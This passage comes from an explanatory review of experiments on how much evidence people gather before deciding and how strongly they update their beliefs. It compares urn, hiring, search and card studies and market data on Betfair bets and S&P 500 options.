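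| Price of a ball | Balls under the best plan | Balls students drew | Best lead at stopping | Students' lead at stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 19.1 | 9.4 | 5 | 2.9 |
| 50 cents | 3.8 | 6.6 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 1 dollar | 1 | 4.2 | 1 | 1.7 |

When the price fell from a dollar to 10 cents, the students slightly more than doubled their number of draws, but they should have made 19 times as many. They stopped at exactly the right moment in 7% of their decisions and within one ball of it in 24%. Their mistakes cost them between 10% and 25% of what they could have earned, compared with about 4% for people in the viewing task who could stop at any moment.

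Descamps and colleagues also told some students that they already had the $20 and would lose it if they guessed wrong. The payoffs were the same, and these students drew no more balls than the others, although fear of a loss could have made them more careful.

The best plan uses 3.8 pieces of evidence on average both for the students who paid 50 cents a ball and for the hiring evaluators, but the students drew 6.6 balls and the evaluators bought 2.3 signals. So the best amount of evidence does not predict whether people will gather too much or too little. Value for money is a better guide. A 50-cent ball was weak evidence and cost one-fortieth of the prize. A signal in the hiring experiment was much stronger and cost 1/130 of the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong verdict. The evaluators bought too little evidence even though it was good value, as did the students when balls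 cost 10 cents.

The two tasks also had different defaults. Balls kept arriving until a student stopped them, while evaluators had to request each signal, which may have led them to buy fewer. But evidence kept arriving by default in the viewing task too, and people there stopped slightly early. The hiring task also capped signals at five, which left evaluators less room to buy too many.

People make similar mistakes when they search for a good option and when they judge whether a claim is true. In *When to stop?*, Bouhlel, Chessa and colleagues (2019) gave 77 participants in France ten options with hidden values between 1 and 100. Each participant had 100 clicks to divide between inspecting options and collecting the value of the one they chose, so each inspection reduced how much they could collect. In one condition, an inspection took ten clicks and revealed the exact value, while in the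 other it took one click and gave a rough estimate.

The best plan is to accept the first option if it is worth more than about 61 when each inspection takes ten clicks, or more than about 87 when it takes one. Participants tended to inspect too many options when inspection took a lot of effort and too few when it took little. Bouhlel and colleagues report that Zwick and colleagues (2003) found the same pattern in an earlier search task. They also describe an estimation task in which Juni and colleagues (2016) found that people gathered too much information when it was expensive, but about the right amount when it was cheap.

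Psychologists had already seen both mistakes in the 1960s, in much smaller experiments that Reshidi and colleagues review. Green and colleagues (1964) had 36 people choose in advance how much information to buy. Edwards and Slovic (1965) had ten people gather it step by step. Each step gave either no information or very precise information, so updating was easy. Both teams found that people sometimes bought too little and sometimes too much. With so few participants, these studies are better evidence that both errors exist than of how common each is.

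Fried and Peterson (1969) compared the two procedures with 20 participants. Those who decided as they went changed their standard for stopping over time, as people later did in the viewing task, but they still did better than when they had to choose the amount of evidence in advance. Reshidi and colleagues found that being able to stop at any moment raised average earnings, even though people used that freedom imperfectly.

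### What people will pay for information

Researchers can also study under-acquisition by asking people for the highest price they would pay for information and comparing it with what the information is worth. In *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice*, Artemov and Pan (2026) did this with 180 participants at the University of Melbourne. Each played a student choosing between two schools. School A was worth 30 Australian dollars, and school B was worth either 40 or 10, with equal probability. School A had one place for three students, who chose in order of priority. Before choosing, a student could pay to learn what school B was worth to them.

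Without more information, the student with first choice should take school A and earn $30. If they learn the value of school B, they can take it when it is worth $40 and take school A otherwise, for an average of $35, so the information is worth $5. The second student can use the information only if school A is still available. If the first student bought the information, school A is left half the time, and the information is worth $2.50 to the second student. If the first student didn't buy it, they always take school A, so the second student couldn't use the information.

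In the main test of willingness to pay, the computer played the roles of the other two students and told the participant whether each had bought the information. Artemov and Pan ran three versions, in which participants knew their place in the order exactly, roughly or not at all. In all three, participants offered less on average than the information was worth, although the evidence for this was weaker when they knew their exact place.

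Participants with a higher place in the order offered more, so they understood that information is worth more to someone who can use it. But when the other students' choices made the information more valuable, participants raised their offers too little. In a later part of the experiment, about 17% offered money for the information even when they had no chance of a place at school A and so could not use it. Artemov and Pan call this curiosity, and found that people who showed it also tended to offer more in the main test.

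Two experiments that Reshidi and colleagues review also found that people respond too weakly to the quality of information. Ambuehl and Li (2018) found that people didn't increase what they would pay by enough as information became more accurate, although they especially valued information that could make them certain. Hoffman (2016) paid business experts to guess the price and quality of real websites and let them buy a signal first. The experts paid too little for strong signals and too much for weak ones. If hiring managers behave the same way, they will spend too much on uninformative interviews or tests and too little on better evidence.

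### The effect of practice

Evaluators in the hiring experiment bought an average of 1.7 signals for their first candidate and 2.5 for each of the next four, based on the counts that Coffman and colleagues report. The share of cases in which they bought none fell from 35% to 22%. The economists suspect that people didn't realize how tedious the filler tasks would be until they had done them. Since evaluators never learned whether their verdicts were right, they had little chance to discover that the signals were worth buying. Even after the first candidate, they bought fewer than three signals half the time.

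More practice with feedback helped the students in the urn task only when they were buying too many balls. Over 80 rounds, the students paying 50 cents or a dollar gradually drew fewer balls, and by the end those paying a dollar drew about one too many. The students paying 10 cents drew too few and did not improve. Bouhlel and colleagues also found that participants learned more when inspecting an option was expensive.

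People improved slightly with practice in the viewing task. Those who could stop at any moment waited for about 2.5 percentage points more certainty in the second 15 rounds than in the first, but they still settled for less certainty as each round went on. Those who had to set a viewing time in advance still chose about 40 seconds in the second 15 rounds, ten more than they should have.

Artemov and Pan gave participants 15 practice rounds before asking the most they would pay for the information. Participants bought it too often at first, but the excess shrank, and in some later rounds they bought it too rarely. The researchers suggest that this practice may help explain why their participants offered too little when several earlier experiments had found the opposite. If so, a study's conclusion could depend on whether it measures people on their first few attempts or after practice.

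### The pattern across studies

The table compares the studies. The last column shows how often someone who followed the best plan would be right. This percentage reflects the price, the prize and the strength of the evidence together, so it gives a common measure of how worthwhile the evidence is. For the urn task, the figures come from the odds formula. For example, a lead of five balls multiplies even odds by 1.5 five times, which gives an 88% chance of being right.

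| Study | Cost of evidence | Optimal amount | Observed amount | Correct under the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffman and colleagues | 5¢ a signal, $6.50 at stake | 3.8 signals | 2.3 signals | 90% |
| Descamps and colleagues, cheap balls | A$0.10 a ball, A$20 at stake | 19.1 balls | 9.4 balls | 88% |
| Reshidi and colleagues, stopping at any time | 40¢ a minute, $2 at stake | 39 seconds | 34 seconds | 81% |
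| Reshidi and colleagues, time fixed in advance | 40¢ a minute, $2 at stake | 30 seconds | 42 seconds | 72% |
| Descamps and colleagues, mid-priced balls | A$0.50 a ball, A$20 at stake | 3.8 balls | 6.6 balls | 69% |
| Descamps and colleagues, expensive balls | A$1 a ball, A$20 at stake | 1 ball | 4.2 balls | 60% |
| Bouhlel and colleagues, expensive inspection | 10 of 100 clicks per option | Depends on values found | Too many options | – |
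| Bouhlel and colleagues, cheap inspection | 1 to 10 of 100 clicks per option | Depends on values found | Too few options | – |
| Artemov and Pan | Participants state their maximum price | Up to A$5, depending on the situation | Too low on average | – |

People gathered too little evidence in the three conditions where the best plan makes them right more than 80% of the time, and too much in the three where it makes them right 72% of the time or less. They seem to adjust too weakly to the value of evidence, so they buy too little when it is good value and too much when it isn't. If so, the evaluators in the hiring experiment bought too few signals because the signals were unusually good value, and they might well have bought too many at a dollar each. Six conditions from three research teams are too few to show exactly where people switch from gathering too little to gathering too much, especially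 as the tasks differ in other ways.

The viewing task does not fit this explanation well. When people had to choose their viewing time in advance, the optimal time fell from 39 seconds to 30, so someone who adjusted too little would have watched for slightly less time than before. Instead, the average rose from 34 seconds to 42, which suggests that choosing in advance makes people gather more for some other reason. Juni and colleagues' estimation task also fits only partly, since people gathered about the right amount when information was cheap.

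The evidence is most mixed when people's choices affect one another. Artemov and Pan's review of earlier work includes a study by Hakimov and colleagues (2023) in which people gathered too much information when its price was high and too little when the price was low. It also lists experiments on school choice (Chen and He, 2021), voting (Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2017) and auctions (Gretschko and Rajko, 2015) in which people gathered too much overall. The value of information in these settings depends partly on what other people do, so it is harder to work out than when one evaluator judges one candidate.

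## Why evaluators stop early

Coffman and colleagues found that evaluators who bought no signals about a candidate had relied more on the comparison with the other group in their initial assessments. Each point of relative advantage raised the initial assessment by 0.28 percentage points among these evaluators, and by 0.14 points among those who went on to buy at least one signal. Relative advantage is 20 points in either direction in an unequal pool, so the comparison shifted assessments by about 6 points among non-buyers and 3 among buyers.

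Evaluators who bought no signals made a larger mistake than those who did, and the signals could have corrected it. They passed a 60% candidate about 16 percentage points more often when the other group was weaker, although the other group's results are irrelevant. Among evaluators who bought signals, the other group made no significant difference to the verdict.

Non-buyers also gave comparable candidates initial assessments 4 to 5 points higher than buyers did. A stronger starting belief reduces the value of evidence, so in principle it could justify buying less. The table extends the earlier calculations to show how much evaluators with different starting beliefs lose by buying nothing, if the verdict is the one that counts for the bonus.

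| Initial assessment | Expected loss from buying nothing |
|---|---|
| 60% | $1.74 |
| 70% | $1.10 |
| 80% | 59¢ |
| 90% | 19¢ |
| 95% | 2¢ |
| 96% | None |

Evaluators who care only about the money should therefore buy at least one signal unless they are more than about 95% sure either way. A shift of 6 points leaves most of them far from that level of certainty. The link between group comparisons and stopping also may not be causal, since someone in a hurry might both judge candidates from a quick look at the group figures and skip the signals.

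### The effect of a confirming signal

Evaluators who had bought a signal were more likely to stop if it agreed with the prior. A confirming first signal lowered the chance of buying another by 3 percentage points, and a confirming second signal lowered it by 8. Coffman and colleagues found no significant effect after the third or fourth signal.

It is partly reasonable to stop earlier when the signals agree. For a 60% candidate, buying more signals is worth 47 cents after a positive first signal and $1.24 after a negative one, net of the price. After two positive signals, it is worth less than 3 cents. A Bayesian would still buy in all these cases, but an evaluator who is tired or unsure has less reason to continue when the signals agree.

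The timing is harder to defend, because confirming signals affected stopping most after the second signal, when the Bayesian always buys another. After three signals, the Bayesian stops if all three agree, which happens 47% of the time when the third signal is confirming and 40% when it is disconfirming. The evaluators' stopping rates differed by less than 2 percentage points at that stage. The comparison is rough, because many evaluators whose first two signals agreed had already stopped.

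Evaluators also responded more strongly to confirming signals when the two groups in the pool differed. A confirming first signal lowered the chance of buying another by 5 percentage points in unequal pools, compared with about 1 point in equal pools. A confirming second signal lowered it by 10 points in unequal pools and 5 points in equal pools, although the evidence for that difference is weaker. A Bayesian would ignore the other group at this stage too. Coffman and colleagues held the initial assessment constant, so the effect is in addition to any bias in the starting belief. Some of it may arise because comparing the groups also changes how evaluators interpret a signal.

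### Effort and small stakes

Evaluators may have stopped because thinking about another signal was not worth the effort. Each verdict had a 1-in-50 chance of counting for the bonus, so a signal worth 50 cents if the verdict counted was worth only 1 cent on average.

Evaluators can't have stopped early to save time, because the filler tasks made the study about three minutes longer for those who could skip signals. Three minutes is worth about 50 cents at the study's base pay, while these evaluators' lower accuracy cost them only about 4 cents each in expected bonus. Someone trying to earn the most per minute would have bought signals just to avoid the fillers. The same motive may explain why so many evaluators bought a fifth signal that couldn't change their verdict. That signal cost a tenth of a cent on average and spared them a filler task.

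Mental effort could still be the reason, since some people may prefer a dull filler task to a new judgment. If each evaluator had a fixed effort cost and otherwise reasoned like the Bayesian, their choices would follow a clear pattern. It is easiest to describe by adding the effort to the price and measuring both in cents on a verdict that counts:

- Above 97.5 cents a signal, the evaluator buys nothing.
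- Between about 67 and 97.5 cents, they buy one signal and stop whatever it shows.
- Between about 31 and 67 cents, they stop after a confirming first signal but continue after a disconfirming one.
- Below about 31 cents, they buy a second signal in either case.

In the experiment, evaluators bought nothing in 25% of cases. After buying one signal, about 17% stopped if it was confirming and 14% if it was disconfirming. Effort costs could explain these figures only if they were mostly very high or very low, with just 3% or so of buyers in the wide range between 31 and 67 cents, which is possible but odd. Differences in evaluators' beliefs would make the pattern less sharp, but an explanation based on effort alone would still overstate how much the signals' content mattered.

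### Misjudging the value of a signal

Evaluators may also have underestimated how much the signals would help. In *Belief updating and the demand for information*, Ambuehl and Li (2018) found that people responded weakly to more accurate information and favored information that might make them certain. They traced both patterns mainly to how people updated their beliefs. Someone who expects a signal to change their mind only a little will not pay much for it, even if the signal justifies a large change.

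Ambuehl and Li also found that people differed consistently in how much they changed their beliefs in response to signals, and that these differences helped predict their choices in two separate tasks. The differences were unrelated to the available measures of mathematical aptitude. In the hiring experiment, no number of signals could make an evaluator certain, so evaluators who valued certainty would have found the signals less attractive.

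Experience does not seem to remove the problem. *How Is Information Valued?* (Hoffman, 2016) studied businesspeople valuing websites, a familiar kind of judgment for them, and found that their demand for signals responded much too weakly to the accuracy of their own guesses. An earlier version of the study, Hoffman's *How is Information (Under-) Valued?*, reports that more than 80% of participants systematically underpaid for highly accurate signals.

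Overconfidence is a plausible reason people stop early, since those who think they already know the answer see little reason to pay for help. Hoffman found that overconfident participants demanded less information, but the mispricing remained after he adjusted the value of the signals for overconfidence and for participants' tendency to misuse what they bought.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) provides the closest parallel to the hiring task. Participants judged which of two decks a card had come from, and in one part of the experiment they could buy up to three cards as signals. When a signal was right 73% of the time, almost the same as in the hiring experiment, the best choice was to buy three. Yet 81% of participants bought fewer, and more than half of all participants bought at most one. Signals that were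 right only 55% or 52.5% of the time were not worth their price, but most participants bought at least one.

These purchases fit how participants judged the cards, since they tended to treat weak signals as stronger than they were and strong signals as weaker. Individual participants who bought more signals also moved their beliefs slightly further on other questions, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.12). Curiosity might explain some purchases of weak signals, and people might avoid the extremes when choosing a number from zero to three. Neither explains why so many chose none or one when the signals were strong.

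An evaluator in the hiring task would have to misjudge the signals badly to buy none for this reason alone. Suppose the evaluator of a 60% candidate believes a signal is right 65% of the time instead of 75%. If the verdict counts, the first signal still seems worth 32.5 cents, more than its 5-cent price. But the verdict has only a 1-in-50 chance of counting, so the signal seems worth about two-thirds of a cent on average, and even a little effort could deter the evaluator. Undervaluing signals and disliking effort therefore reinforce each other, and Coffman and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

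### Looking only one signal ahead

If evaluators used the shortcut of looking only one signal ahead, all of them would stop after a confirming first signal and none would stop after a disconfirming one. About 17% and 14% stopped, respectively, so few evaluators can have been using this shortcut at that point.

The shortcut of looking only one signal ahead could still explain some of the cases in which evaluators bought no signals. If the initial assessment is above about 74%, a single negative signal either leaves the verdict unchanged or improves it too little to justify the price. An evaluator using the shortcut will therefore buy nothing at 80%, although a full plan would be worth 59 cents. Group comparisons could push some assessments past that point. Comparing how often evaluators bought nothing just below and just above 74% would show whether this happened.

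### Random error

People may also have the right aim but carry it out imprecisely. In this account, a person compares the value of stopping with the value of continuing but perceives the difference with random noise, so they choose wrongly more often when the two values are close. Descamps and colleagues call these mistakes Fechner errors and show that they can explain why students in their urn task drew too few balls when the best plan called for many draws and too many when it called for few.

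Because stopping is final, the same noise tends to make people draw too few balls when they should draw many, and too many when they should draw few. Someone who should draw 19 balls has many chances to stop by accident, and a single accident ends the drawing. If they make that mistake 5% of the time at each ball, they will get through all 19 only 38% of the time. Someone who should draw one ball has little room to draw too few, so most of their errors are in drawing too many.

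This account fits several features of the hiring experiment. The best plan takes at least three signals, so random errors would mostly make evaluators stop too early. Evaluators also bought signals that couldn't affect their verdicts, and they were slightly more likely to stop when continuing was worth less. The noise would have to be large, which is plausible because the actual differences in value were only a cent or two after allowing for the lottery.

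About 170 of the 1,594 evaluators in the chosen-evidence treatment never bought anything for any of their five candidates. Random error does not explain this. If each evaluator had an independent 25% chance of buying nothing for each candidate, only one or two would have bought nothing all five times. These evaluators must have differed from the rest in some lasting way, such as how much they disliked the task or how little they trusted the signals.

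The behavior of the other evaluators, who bought at least one signal during the study, is easier to reconcile with random error, though not perfectly. They bought no signals in 16% of their cases, and they stopped after the first signal at the same rate. Continuing is worth about twice as much on average before the first signal as after it, so random error should lead them to stop less often before the first signal.

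### Ambiguity

The explanations so far assume that evaluators start from a single probability. Someone who faces *ambiguity* has only a range in mind, such as "between 30% and 70%". An ambiguity-averse person judges each option by the least favorable probability in that range. In the theoretical paper *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping* (2022), Auster, Che and Mierendorff work out how this affects evidence gathering.

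In one example, the head of a biotech company is looking for proof that a drug works. A single successful result would be enough, and each failure makes success less likely. After many failures, a Bayesian would give up. An ambiguity-averse executive still worries that the drug works and the tests have been unlucky, and therefore keeps testing for too long.

At an earlier stage, the same executive worries more that the drug doesn't work and that the search will waste money. If they foresee that they will later refuse to quit, they may stop now to prevent it, well before a Bayesian would. In the model, they choose when to stop at random, because an unpredictable stopping time protects them against both bad outcomes. The same attitude can therefore lead people to gather too much evidence or too little. Greater ambiguity makes stopping times vary more, and the main results are the same in a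 version of the model where evidence arrives gradually.

The hiring experiment gave evaluators little reason to behave this way. They knew the group shares and the signals' accuracy and price. An evaluator who later refused to stop could waste at most 25 cents, so stopping early to prevent that would make little sense. Evaluators may still have felt unsure about individual candidates, since only 17% reported the stated share as their initial assessment. Ambiguity seems more relevant to a real manager, who doesn't know how many applicants are suitable or how reliable a reference is.

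### Misjudging when the decision will come

People also seem to overestimate how much evidence they will use. *People use less information than they think to make up their minds* (Klein and O'Brien, 2018) reports seven studies in which people expected themselves and others to weigh more evidence before reaching a conclusion than they actually did. As a result, they overpaid for decision aids and overvalued long trial periods. The studies covered judgments of peers, potential spouses and political candidates, among others. Holzmeister and colleagues (2024) later replicated Klein and O'Brien's finding in a project in which only 14 of 26 replications succeeded.

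This could explain why, in the viewing task, people who fixed their time in advance watched for too long, while people who decided as they went stopped slightly early. The first group may have expected to stay unsure for longer than they would have. But the finding is about the gap between what people predict and what they do, and doesn't explain why they make up their minds so quickly. Evaluators in the hiring experiment decided one signal at a time whether to continue, so they didn't need to predict how many they would want.

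In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) suggest that people rarely consider what information they might be missing, so they assume they have enough. They tested this with 1,261 people, some of whom read only about half of the relevant information about a hypothetical situation. The idea applies best when nothing draws attention to the missing information. It applies less well to the hiring experiment, where evaluators were offered more information before every verdict, so those who stopped knew they were leaving some unseen.

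### When unequal attention makes sense

Evaluators with limited attention can sensibly stop early for some candidates and not others. Bartoš and colleagues (2016) developed this idea in *Attention Discrimination* and tested it in field experiments with employers and landlords. According to Coffman and colleagues' summary, evaluators examined minority applicants more closely in markets where the aim was to weed out a few bad applicants, and less closely where it was to pick out a few good ones.

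The odds formula shows why. Suppose a landlord accepts any applicant with more than a 30% chance of being a good tenant. With signals as accurate as those in the hiring experiment, one negative signal lowers a 60% applicant to 33%, who still gets the apartment, but lowers a 40% applicant to 18%, who doesn't. A landlord who can check only one thing about one applicant should choose the 40% applicant. Now suppose an employer interviews only people with more than a 70% chance of being suitable. One positive signal raises a 60% applicant to 82%, which is enough, but raises a 40% applicant only to 67%. This employer should look more closely at the 60% applicant.

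Both choices are reasonable for the evaluator but can still harm people in the less favored group. The employer never learns which of the 40% applicants are good, and the landlord finds more reasons to reject people from the group under closer scrutiny.

The hiring experiment does not fit this pattern. Both mistakes carry the same penalty there, so the dividing line is 50%, and candidates at 40% and 60% are equally close to it. An evaluator who allocated attention rationally would treat them alike, and the number of signals evaluators bought did not differ significantly between pools. But they bought too few signals about everyone and relied on group figures instead.

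Evaluators might also avoid evidence that could challenge a judgment they want to make. Coffman and colleagues describe experiments by Eyting (2023) in which people were more likely to seek information that suited their motives and used it to justify discrimination. In Coffman and colleagues' own study, evaluators favored whichever group, men or women, had the higher share of qualified candidates, which points more to errors in thinking than to a wish to favor one gender.

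### Telling the explanations apart

Effort, undervalued signals and random error are all still plausible explanations for why evaluators stopped early in the hiring experiment, and they may well act together. Three changes to the experiment would help separate their effects.

| Change | If effort is the cause | If evaluators undervalue signals | If random error is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every verdict counts for the bonus | They buy many more signals | They buy about as many as before | They make fewer mistakes of both kinds |
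| The screen shows how much more signals would improve the chance of a correct verdict | Little changes | They buy close to the best number | Some mistakes remain |
| Signals are too weak to be worth their price | They buy none | They buy too many | They buy too many |

The existing data could provide another test. About 1,900 times, evaluators in the chosen-evidence treatment bought two signals that conflicted. Two conflicting signals return an evaluator to their starting belief, where the next signal is worth as much as the first was. If every signal takes the same effort, an evaluator who bought the first should therefore also buy a third. If many evaluators stopped after two conflicting signals, either the effort grew with each signal or something other than effort made them stop.

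## How far a single signal moves belief

An evaluator who barely changes their mind when a signal arrives has little reason to pay for one, so people who undervalue evidence may also respond to it too weakly. Researchers mostly measure the response with an equation that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980:

log posterior odds = d × log prior odds + c × log likelihood ratio

This is the odds formula written in logarithms, with a weight on each part. Bayes' rule sets both weights to 1. If c, the weight on the signal, is below 1, the person under-infers. If it is above 1, the person *over-infers*, or treats the signal as stronger evidence than it is. If d, the weight on the prior, is below 1, the person gives the prior too little weight, which psychologists call *base-rate neglect*. The weights describe how people update but don't explain why they update that way.

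If a candidate has a 60% prior and a positive signal should triple the odds, Bayes' rule raises the probability to 82%. An evaluator with c = 0.7 and d = 1 multiplies the odds by only 3 to the power of 0.7, or 2.16, which raises them from 1.5 to 3.24 and the probability to 76%. After a negative signal, the same evaluator lowers the probability to 41%, compared with 33% under Bayes' rule. The evaluator still reaches the same verdict as Bayes' rule in both cases. A negative signal would fail to reverse the verdict on this candidate only if c were below 0.37.

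The weight c is easiest to estimate when the prior is 50%, because the log prior odds are then zero and d has no effect. In that case, c is the log of the reported odds divided by the log of the correct odds. Someone who should answer 75% but answers 70% has a c of 0.77. With any other prior, a low answer could come from either weight. For example, an evaluator with c = 1 and d = 0.5 would put the 60% candidate at about 79% after a positive signal, and so would one with c = 0.86 and d = 1.

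### Conservatism

The psychologist Ward Edwards and his student Larry Phillips began comparing people's judgments with Bayes' rule in the early 1960s. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, quotes an example that Edwards used to explain what they found. One urn holds 70% red poker chips and 30% blue, and another holds the reverse. Someone picks an urn at random and draws 12 chips, eight red and four blue. How likely is it that the chips came from the mostly red urn?

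The correct answer is 97%, but most people say 70% or 80%. There are four more red chips than blue, and each of the four multiplies the odds by 7/3, which brings them to about 30 to 1. A single red chip would justify 70%, so people who give that answer after twelve chips have a c of only 0.25.

Researchers called these tasks bookbag-and-poker-chip experiments, after the containers and chips they used. Participants usually saw one chip at a time and revised their estimate after each. In one experiment, Phillips and Edwards (1966) collected 480 estimates by having people divide 100 washers between two pegs, according to Lejarraga and Hertwig's *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality* (2021). In 1968 Edwards concluded that people change their opinions in an orderly way, usually in proportion to what Bayes' rule requires, but that the change "is insufficient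 in amount". This insufficient updating became known as *conservatism*.

In 1972 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky rejected the idea that people are conservative Bayesians, writing that they are not Bayesian at all. Their later work drew attention to base-rate neglect. Benjamin points out that conservatism and base-rate neglect are compatible, because people can give too little weight to both the signal (c below 1) and the prior (d below 1). Many psychologists had taken the two findings to be opposites, since a conservative person seems to cling to the prior while someone who neglects base rates ignores it.

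Lejarraga and Hertwig trace much of the disagreement to a change in method. Edwards's participants watched evidence build up and gave many answers, while Kahneman and Tversky's read a short description and answered once. Under-inference still occurred with written descriptions, though. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, two-thirds of the cards in one deck carried one mark, and two-thirds of the cards in the other carried a different mark. Given a sample of eight cards with the first mark and four with the second, the median participant put the probability that it came from the first deck at 70%, when the correct answer was 94%.

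### Estimates from half a century of experiments

In a 2019 handbook chapter, Benjamin pooled results from 16 papers in which people saw all their signals at once. In problems with even priors, the average c was 0.20, or 0.38 in experiments that paid for accuracy. Those figures include many problems with large samples, where people under-infer most. The average for a single signal was much closer to 1, at 0.70 across 16 problems and 0.86 across the seven from experiments that paid for accuracy.

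Eight other papers estimated c and d together from experiments in which people updated after each new signal. Their estimates of c ranged from 0.25 to 1.23, with a weighted average of 0.53. With that average c, an evaluator who used the prior correctly would raise a candidate's probability from 60% to 73% after one positive signal.

Benjamin calls under-inference "by far the dominant direction of bias" because it also appears in most of the experiments that did not qualify for the pooled analysis, including many with more than two kinds of signal. The evidence is weaker for a single signal when people are paid for accuracy, because the estimate of 0.86 is less than two standard errors below 1 and comes from only seven problems.

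The exceptions in the review tend to involve weak evidence. Peterson and Miller (1965) found over-inference from a single weak signal, which appeared 60% of the time if one claim was true and 43% of the time if the other was. When the two rates were 83% and 17%, people under-inferred. Several later experiments also found over-inference when the rates were close together. In almost every study that varied only the signals' diagnosticity, c fell as the signals became more accurate. If c keeps rising as signals get weaker, it should pass 1 at some point.

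### Over-inference from weak signals

Almost no one had tested signals that weak in the standard task. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler examined the 21 papers with symmetric signals in Benjamin's review. Whenever people in those papers saw just one signal, its diagnosticity was at least 0.6. A reliable finding of under-inference might therefore reflect the range of signals researchers chose.

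The three economists assume that people usually know which direction a piece of news should move their beliefs, but not how far. For example, a manager knows that a warm reference favors a candidate, but not whether it should double or triple the odds. In their model, a person's estimate of a signal's strength is right on average but imprecise. Because people know it is imprecise, they adjust it toward the strength of a typical signal, so they overestimate the strength of weak signals and underestimate the strength of strong ones.

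To turn this into a formula, the economists define a signal's strength, S, as the size of its log likelihood ratio. A signal that is right 75% of the time has a strength of 1.10, and one that is right 55% of the time has a strength of 0.20. If both the strengths and the errors in estimating them follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then

average perceived strength = k × S^β

The exponent β lies between 0 and 1 and is closer to 1 when people's estimates are more precise. Dividing both sides by S gives c = k × S^(β − 1), so c falls as signals get stronger and crosses 1 at a single point.

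Augenblick and colleagues tested the model in March 2021 with 500 people recruited on Prolific. The economists used the two-deck task from the previous section, with both decks equally likely and a single card as the evidence. One deck had more spades and the other more diamonds, in mirror-image proportions, so the card's suit was a signal of which deck it came from. The signal had 16 levels of strength, pointing to the correct deck between 50.5% and 95% of the time. The decks held 337 or 1,665 cards, so people had no obvious round answer. Each person judged 12 cards.

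Stronger signals moved people further, but the increase was smaller than Bayes' rule prescribes. People treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. The best-fitting values were k = 0.88 and β = 0.76, which put the crossover from overreaction to underreaction at a diagnosticity of 0.64. The table shows how the average participant would respond to different signals when starting from 50%, based on these values.

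| How often the signal is right | Implied c | Belief after the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 1.53 | 53.8% |
| 55% | 1.29 | 56.5% |
| 60% | 1.09 | 60.9% |
| 64% | 1.00 | 64% |
| 75% | 0.86 | 72% |
| 90% | 0.73 | 83% |
| 95% | 0.68 | 88% |

Over-inference from weak signals is large as a ratio but amounts to only a percentage point or two, while people update about seven points too little after the strongest signals. Overreacting to one weak signal therefore causes little error, but the bias matters more for someone who overreacts to each item in a long stream of weak news.

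A second experiment, in March 2024, gave another 500 people two, three or four decks, so the prior for one particular deck was 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4. The crossover came at 0.68. People neglected the prior slightly, but allowing for this barely changed the other estimates. The exact crossover is uncertain. A 2023 draft of *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* reported no clear bias in either direction between 0.6 and two-thirds.

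### Where the hiring experiment falls

The hiring experiment's diagnosticity of 0.75 is above both crossovers, so evaluators should under-infer slightly. The fitted curves from both card experiments give a c of 0.86 at this strength, the same as Benjamin's average for a single signal in experiments that paid for accuracy. An evaluator with that c treats the signal as if it were right 72% of the time, so a positive signal would move a 60% candidate to 79%, less than three points below the Bayesian answer. Such mild under-inference would not by itself stop people from buying evidence, since the first signal would still seem worth 78 cents when the verdict counts.

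The two tasks also differ in ways that could change the estimate. The instructions in the hiring experiment gave the signal's accuracy, while people in the card experiments had to work it out from proportions such as 202 cards out of 337. If imprecise estimates of accuracy cause the bias, evaluators might under-infer less. But evaluators who start from 60% or 40% have to combine two numbers, while someone who starts from 50% can repeat the signal's accuracy as their answer.

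### Basketball, betting and the stock market

People might handle familiar evidence better than cards and percentages. In April 2024, Augenblick and colleagues gave 500 basketball fans scenarios from imaginary professional games. Each scenario began with 2 minutes 40 seconds left in one of the four quarters, and the fans were told the score and a team's actual chance of winning. They then learned whether the next shot went in and estimated the chance again, repeating this for four possessions in each quarter. The researchers compared the fans' estimates with those from a sports website that draws on past games.

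A basket late in the game is much stronger evidence about who will win than the same basket early on. The fans understood this but adjusted too little. They gave events in the first quarter about 1.6 times the correct weight and events in the fourth quarter less than two-thirds of it. They switched from overreacting to underreacting around the third quarter. The bias was stronger than in the card experiments, even though the fans were judging a game they knew well.

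The economists also looked for the pattern in markets, where people have more money at stake. Nobody knows the correct probability there, so they used a property of Bayesian beliefs that can be tested without it. They measured the *movement* of a belief by adding up the squares of each change in probability. They measured *uncertainty* as the probability times one minus the probability, which is 0.25 at 50% and zero once the outcome is known. For a Bayesian, average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty.

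Suppose someone starts with a belief of 50%, receives a signal that is right 75% of the time, and then learns the truth. Uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p) for a belief p, falls by 0.25. A Bayesian goes to 75% or 25% after the signal and then to 0% or 100%, and the squared changes add up to 0.25 on average. That average is 0.28 for someone who overreacts to the signal and goes to 80% or 20%, and 0.23 for someone who goes only to 70% or 30%.

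Augenblick and colleagues applied this test to more than 5 million bets placed on the Betfair exchange between 2006 and 2014, covering about 260,000 games in five sports. They also used 1996–2018 prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Option prices show how likely traders think the index is to end up in a given range on a given date. In both markets, news is weak evidence about the final result early on and becomes strong evidence near the end.

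Prices moved too much early and mostly too little near the end. In basketball betting, the switch came around the end of the third quarter, about when the fans had switched. In the options market, it came roughly ten trading days before the options expired. For every extra unit of uncertainty that news removed, movement should have risen by one unit. It rose by 0.81 to 0.95 units in the five sports and by 0.68 in the options market, or 0.73 after adjusting for traders' risk aversion.

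The market results are less direct evidence of how people read a signal, because a price reflects only the active traders and time to the end of the game is a proxy for signal strength. Base-rate neglect can also produce too much movement, as the economists acknowledge. It less easily explains too little movement near the end, so the reversal is the more informative part of the result.

Their explanation applies only to news that people notice and whose direction they understand. People may ignore very weak evidence altogether, and so infer too little from it. Someone who can't tell whether a reference is favorable will also tend to stay near their starting belief.

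### Good news and bad news

In the hiring experiment, positive and negative signals are equally strong, and evaluators have no financial reason to prefer either. People may respond differently when the news is about themselves.

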